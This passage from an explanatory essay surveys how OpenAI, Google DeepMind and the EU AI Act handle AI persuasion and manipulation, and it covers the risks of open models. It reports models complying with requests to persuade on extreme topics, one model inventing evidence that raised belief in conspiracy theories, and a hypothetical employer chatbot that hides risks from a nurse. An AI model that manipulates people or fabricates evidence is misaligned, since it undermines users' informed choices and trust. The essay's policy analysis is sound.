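OpenAI has put manipulation back on its official list of risks to meet legal requirements. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document published in May 2026, explains how the company meets a California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026). The framework lists harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, as one of four systemic risks. OpenAI sets out three tiers of capability for each of the other three risks, but none for manipulation. It describes its approach as exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing before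 release.

Monitoring can detect a network of accounts that sends thousands of similar messages. It is less likely to detect a company that quietly adds a one-sided instruction to its own chatbot, because each reply may look like an ordinary answer with accurate facts.

OpenAI's rules for customers are stricter. Its *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on November 20, ban using its services to manipulate or deceive people, or for political campaigning or lobbying. In its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets rules for model behaviour, the company had already pledged not to allow "targeted or scaled" manipulation.

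OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* explains what counts as campaigning. Customers may not use the company's models to mass-produce messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, run a campaign chatbot for the public, or decide which voters get which message. They may use the models to draft a speech that a person will give. OpenAI says the limits are meant to give society more time to adapt to AI.

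These rules fit the evidence better than a ban on personal data, because they cover generic messages, tailored messages and the choice of audience. Their main gap is issue advocacy. A chatbot that argues for a higher pension age when no ballot measure is planned falls outside this definition of campaigning, although the bans on lobbying and manipulation might apply. Yet most experiments that found large effects were about policies like this one.

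Enforcement also depends largely on OpenAI detecting violations, because models rarely refuse to argue about policy. In the two experiments by Chen and colleagues, models from four companies agreed to persuade in every conversation but one, in which Claude discussed both sides instead.

Models are more likely to refuse on extreme topics, but refusal rates differ by company. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked recent models to persuade people on subjects such as radicalization and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost every request. But Claude does not refuse on every harmful subject. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues explicitly allowed models to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6 increased belief in conspiracy theories more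 than any other model they tested.

Google's result is striking because the company's safety rules treat manipulation more formally than OpenAI's do. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* as a critical capability level, a level of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm. The category remains in version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026. But tests of how well a model can manipulate do not ensure that it will refuse to do so.

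Google DeepMind also separates manipulation from beneficial persuasion. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) defines beneficial persuasion as using facts and evidence to help people make choices in their own interest. But a chatbot can also use facts and evidence to serve someone else's interest. For example, the nurse's employer could have its chatbot list true advantages of extra shifts and leave out the risks of working while exhausted.

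Akbulut and colleagues partly address this problem by requiring rational persuasion to have transparent goals. The employer's chatbot would fail that requirement because the nurse doesn't know its goal. But leaving out relevant facts is not one of the eight tactics they counted, so their measure could miss the manipulation.

### What the EU AI Act covers

According to Akbulut and colleagues, Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that gives a healthy adult accurate reasons to support a higher pension age neither uses subliminal techniques nor exploits a vulnerability. The nurse has a better case, because the chatbot would be exploiting burnout and money worries, but someone would still have to show that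 the harm was significant.

The threshold protects ordinary advertising and political argument, but it also makes the law hard to apply to small effects on many people. If a chatbot moved a million voters by one point each, the harm to each voter would be slight, even if the combined effect changed a close election. Akbulut and colleagues count lesser harms in their tests partly because small harms to individuals can add up to large harm to society.

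Under the voluntary code of practice, developers of general-purpose models assess risks across a whole model, including manipulation, whereas Article 5 bans particular practices. Assessing the whole model could help with harms spread across many people, but the code leaves developers much discretion. Under its framework, OpenAI can list manipulation as a systemic risk without setting a level of persuasion at which it would withhold a model.

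### Models that anyone can download

All these safeguards are weaker against open models, which people can download and run on their own computers. The developer can't monitor users' conversations or close their accounts, and users can remove instructions to be accurate or balanced.

Such a model can be very persuasive. In the UK experiment, a reward model raised the effect of a small version of Llama 3.1 from about 6 to 9 percentage points, enough to match the August 2024 GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues think the method could have a larger effect, because the reward model chose only among drafts written from the same prompt. A persuader could therefore get about the same effect as with a leading 2024 model, even if every large developer had strict safeguards.

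The small model still depended partly on OpenAI, because the reward model that chose among its replies was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service. OpenAI could close an account used this way if it broke the company's rules. It now also bans customers from using its models to score or select training material for competing models, though this may not cover scoring replies during a conversation. A persuader could avoid these restrictions by training an open reward model, but the experiment does not show how well that would work.

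Training data are another obstacle. The reward model learned from 56,283 conversations with measured changes in opinion. At the £12 an hour that participants in the later contests with experts received, and nine minutes per conversation, collecting that many would cost about £100,000 in payments alone:

56,283 × 0.15 hours × £12 ≈ £101,000

A government or a well-funded campaign could afford that, but many fraudsters could not. The UK's AI Security Institute does not let researchers share such transcripts with third parties, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models. This restriction makes the research harder to check, but it is one of the few safeguards that also make open models harder to misuse.

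Platforms and telephone companies can also limit persuasion by open models. A persuader who runs Llama on a laptop still needs accounts, phone numbers or advertisements to reach people. Rules for mass messaging and fake accounts apply whichever model writes the text. These rules may also prevent more persuasion than controls on the argument, because finding an audience is usually harder than writing a convincing message. They don't help when people start the conversation themselves, but those people mostly use chatbots from large companies, where developers' safeguards apply.

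### Information and the choice of positions

The features that make chatbots persuasive also make them useful. Someone deciding how to vote may want 20 relevant facts, quickly and in plain language. The debunking dialogues used the same kind of evidence-rich conversation to reduce false beliefs. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also cite Luettgau and colleagues (2026), who found that conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet.

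Whether persuasive AI leaves people better informed depends on what it replaces. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that much existing political advocacy is selective or misleading, so even an imperfect chatbot could be an improvement. Persuasive AI could also help small charities compete with richer organizations. But a chatbot that replaces a careful newspaper article could leave people worse informed, and they may not be able to absorb a rapid stream of claims.

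This is a good reason not to limit the amount of information in all conversations. It is a much weaker objection to requiring accuracy or banning hidden persuasive goals, because people who want information lose little when a chatbot stops inventing facts or discloses whom it works for.

Safeguards inside a model also give power to whoever writes them. If both sides in a referendum rely on the same few models, a developer could influence the result by allowing its model to argue for only one side. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues warn that this could happen even if everyone had equal access to the models. Most people would accept a model refusing to promote child abuse, but if it refused to argue for lower immigration or higher taxes, a private company would be making a political decision.

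Outsiders could test for this by asking a model to argue both sides of many disputes and comparing how often it refuses, how accurate its claims are and how much each side's arguments change opinions. Unequal refusals on ordinary policy questions would be a clear warning, but unequal persuasion would be harder to interpret because one side may have better evidence. If so, a developer that adjusted its model until both sides were equally persuasive would be helping the side with the weaker case.
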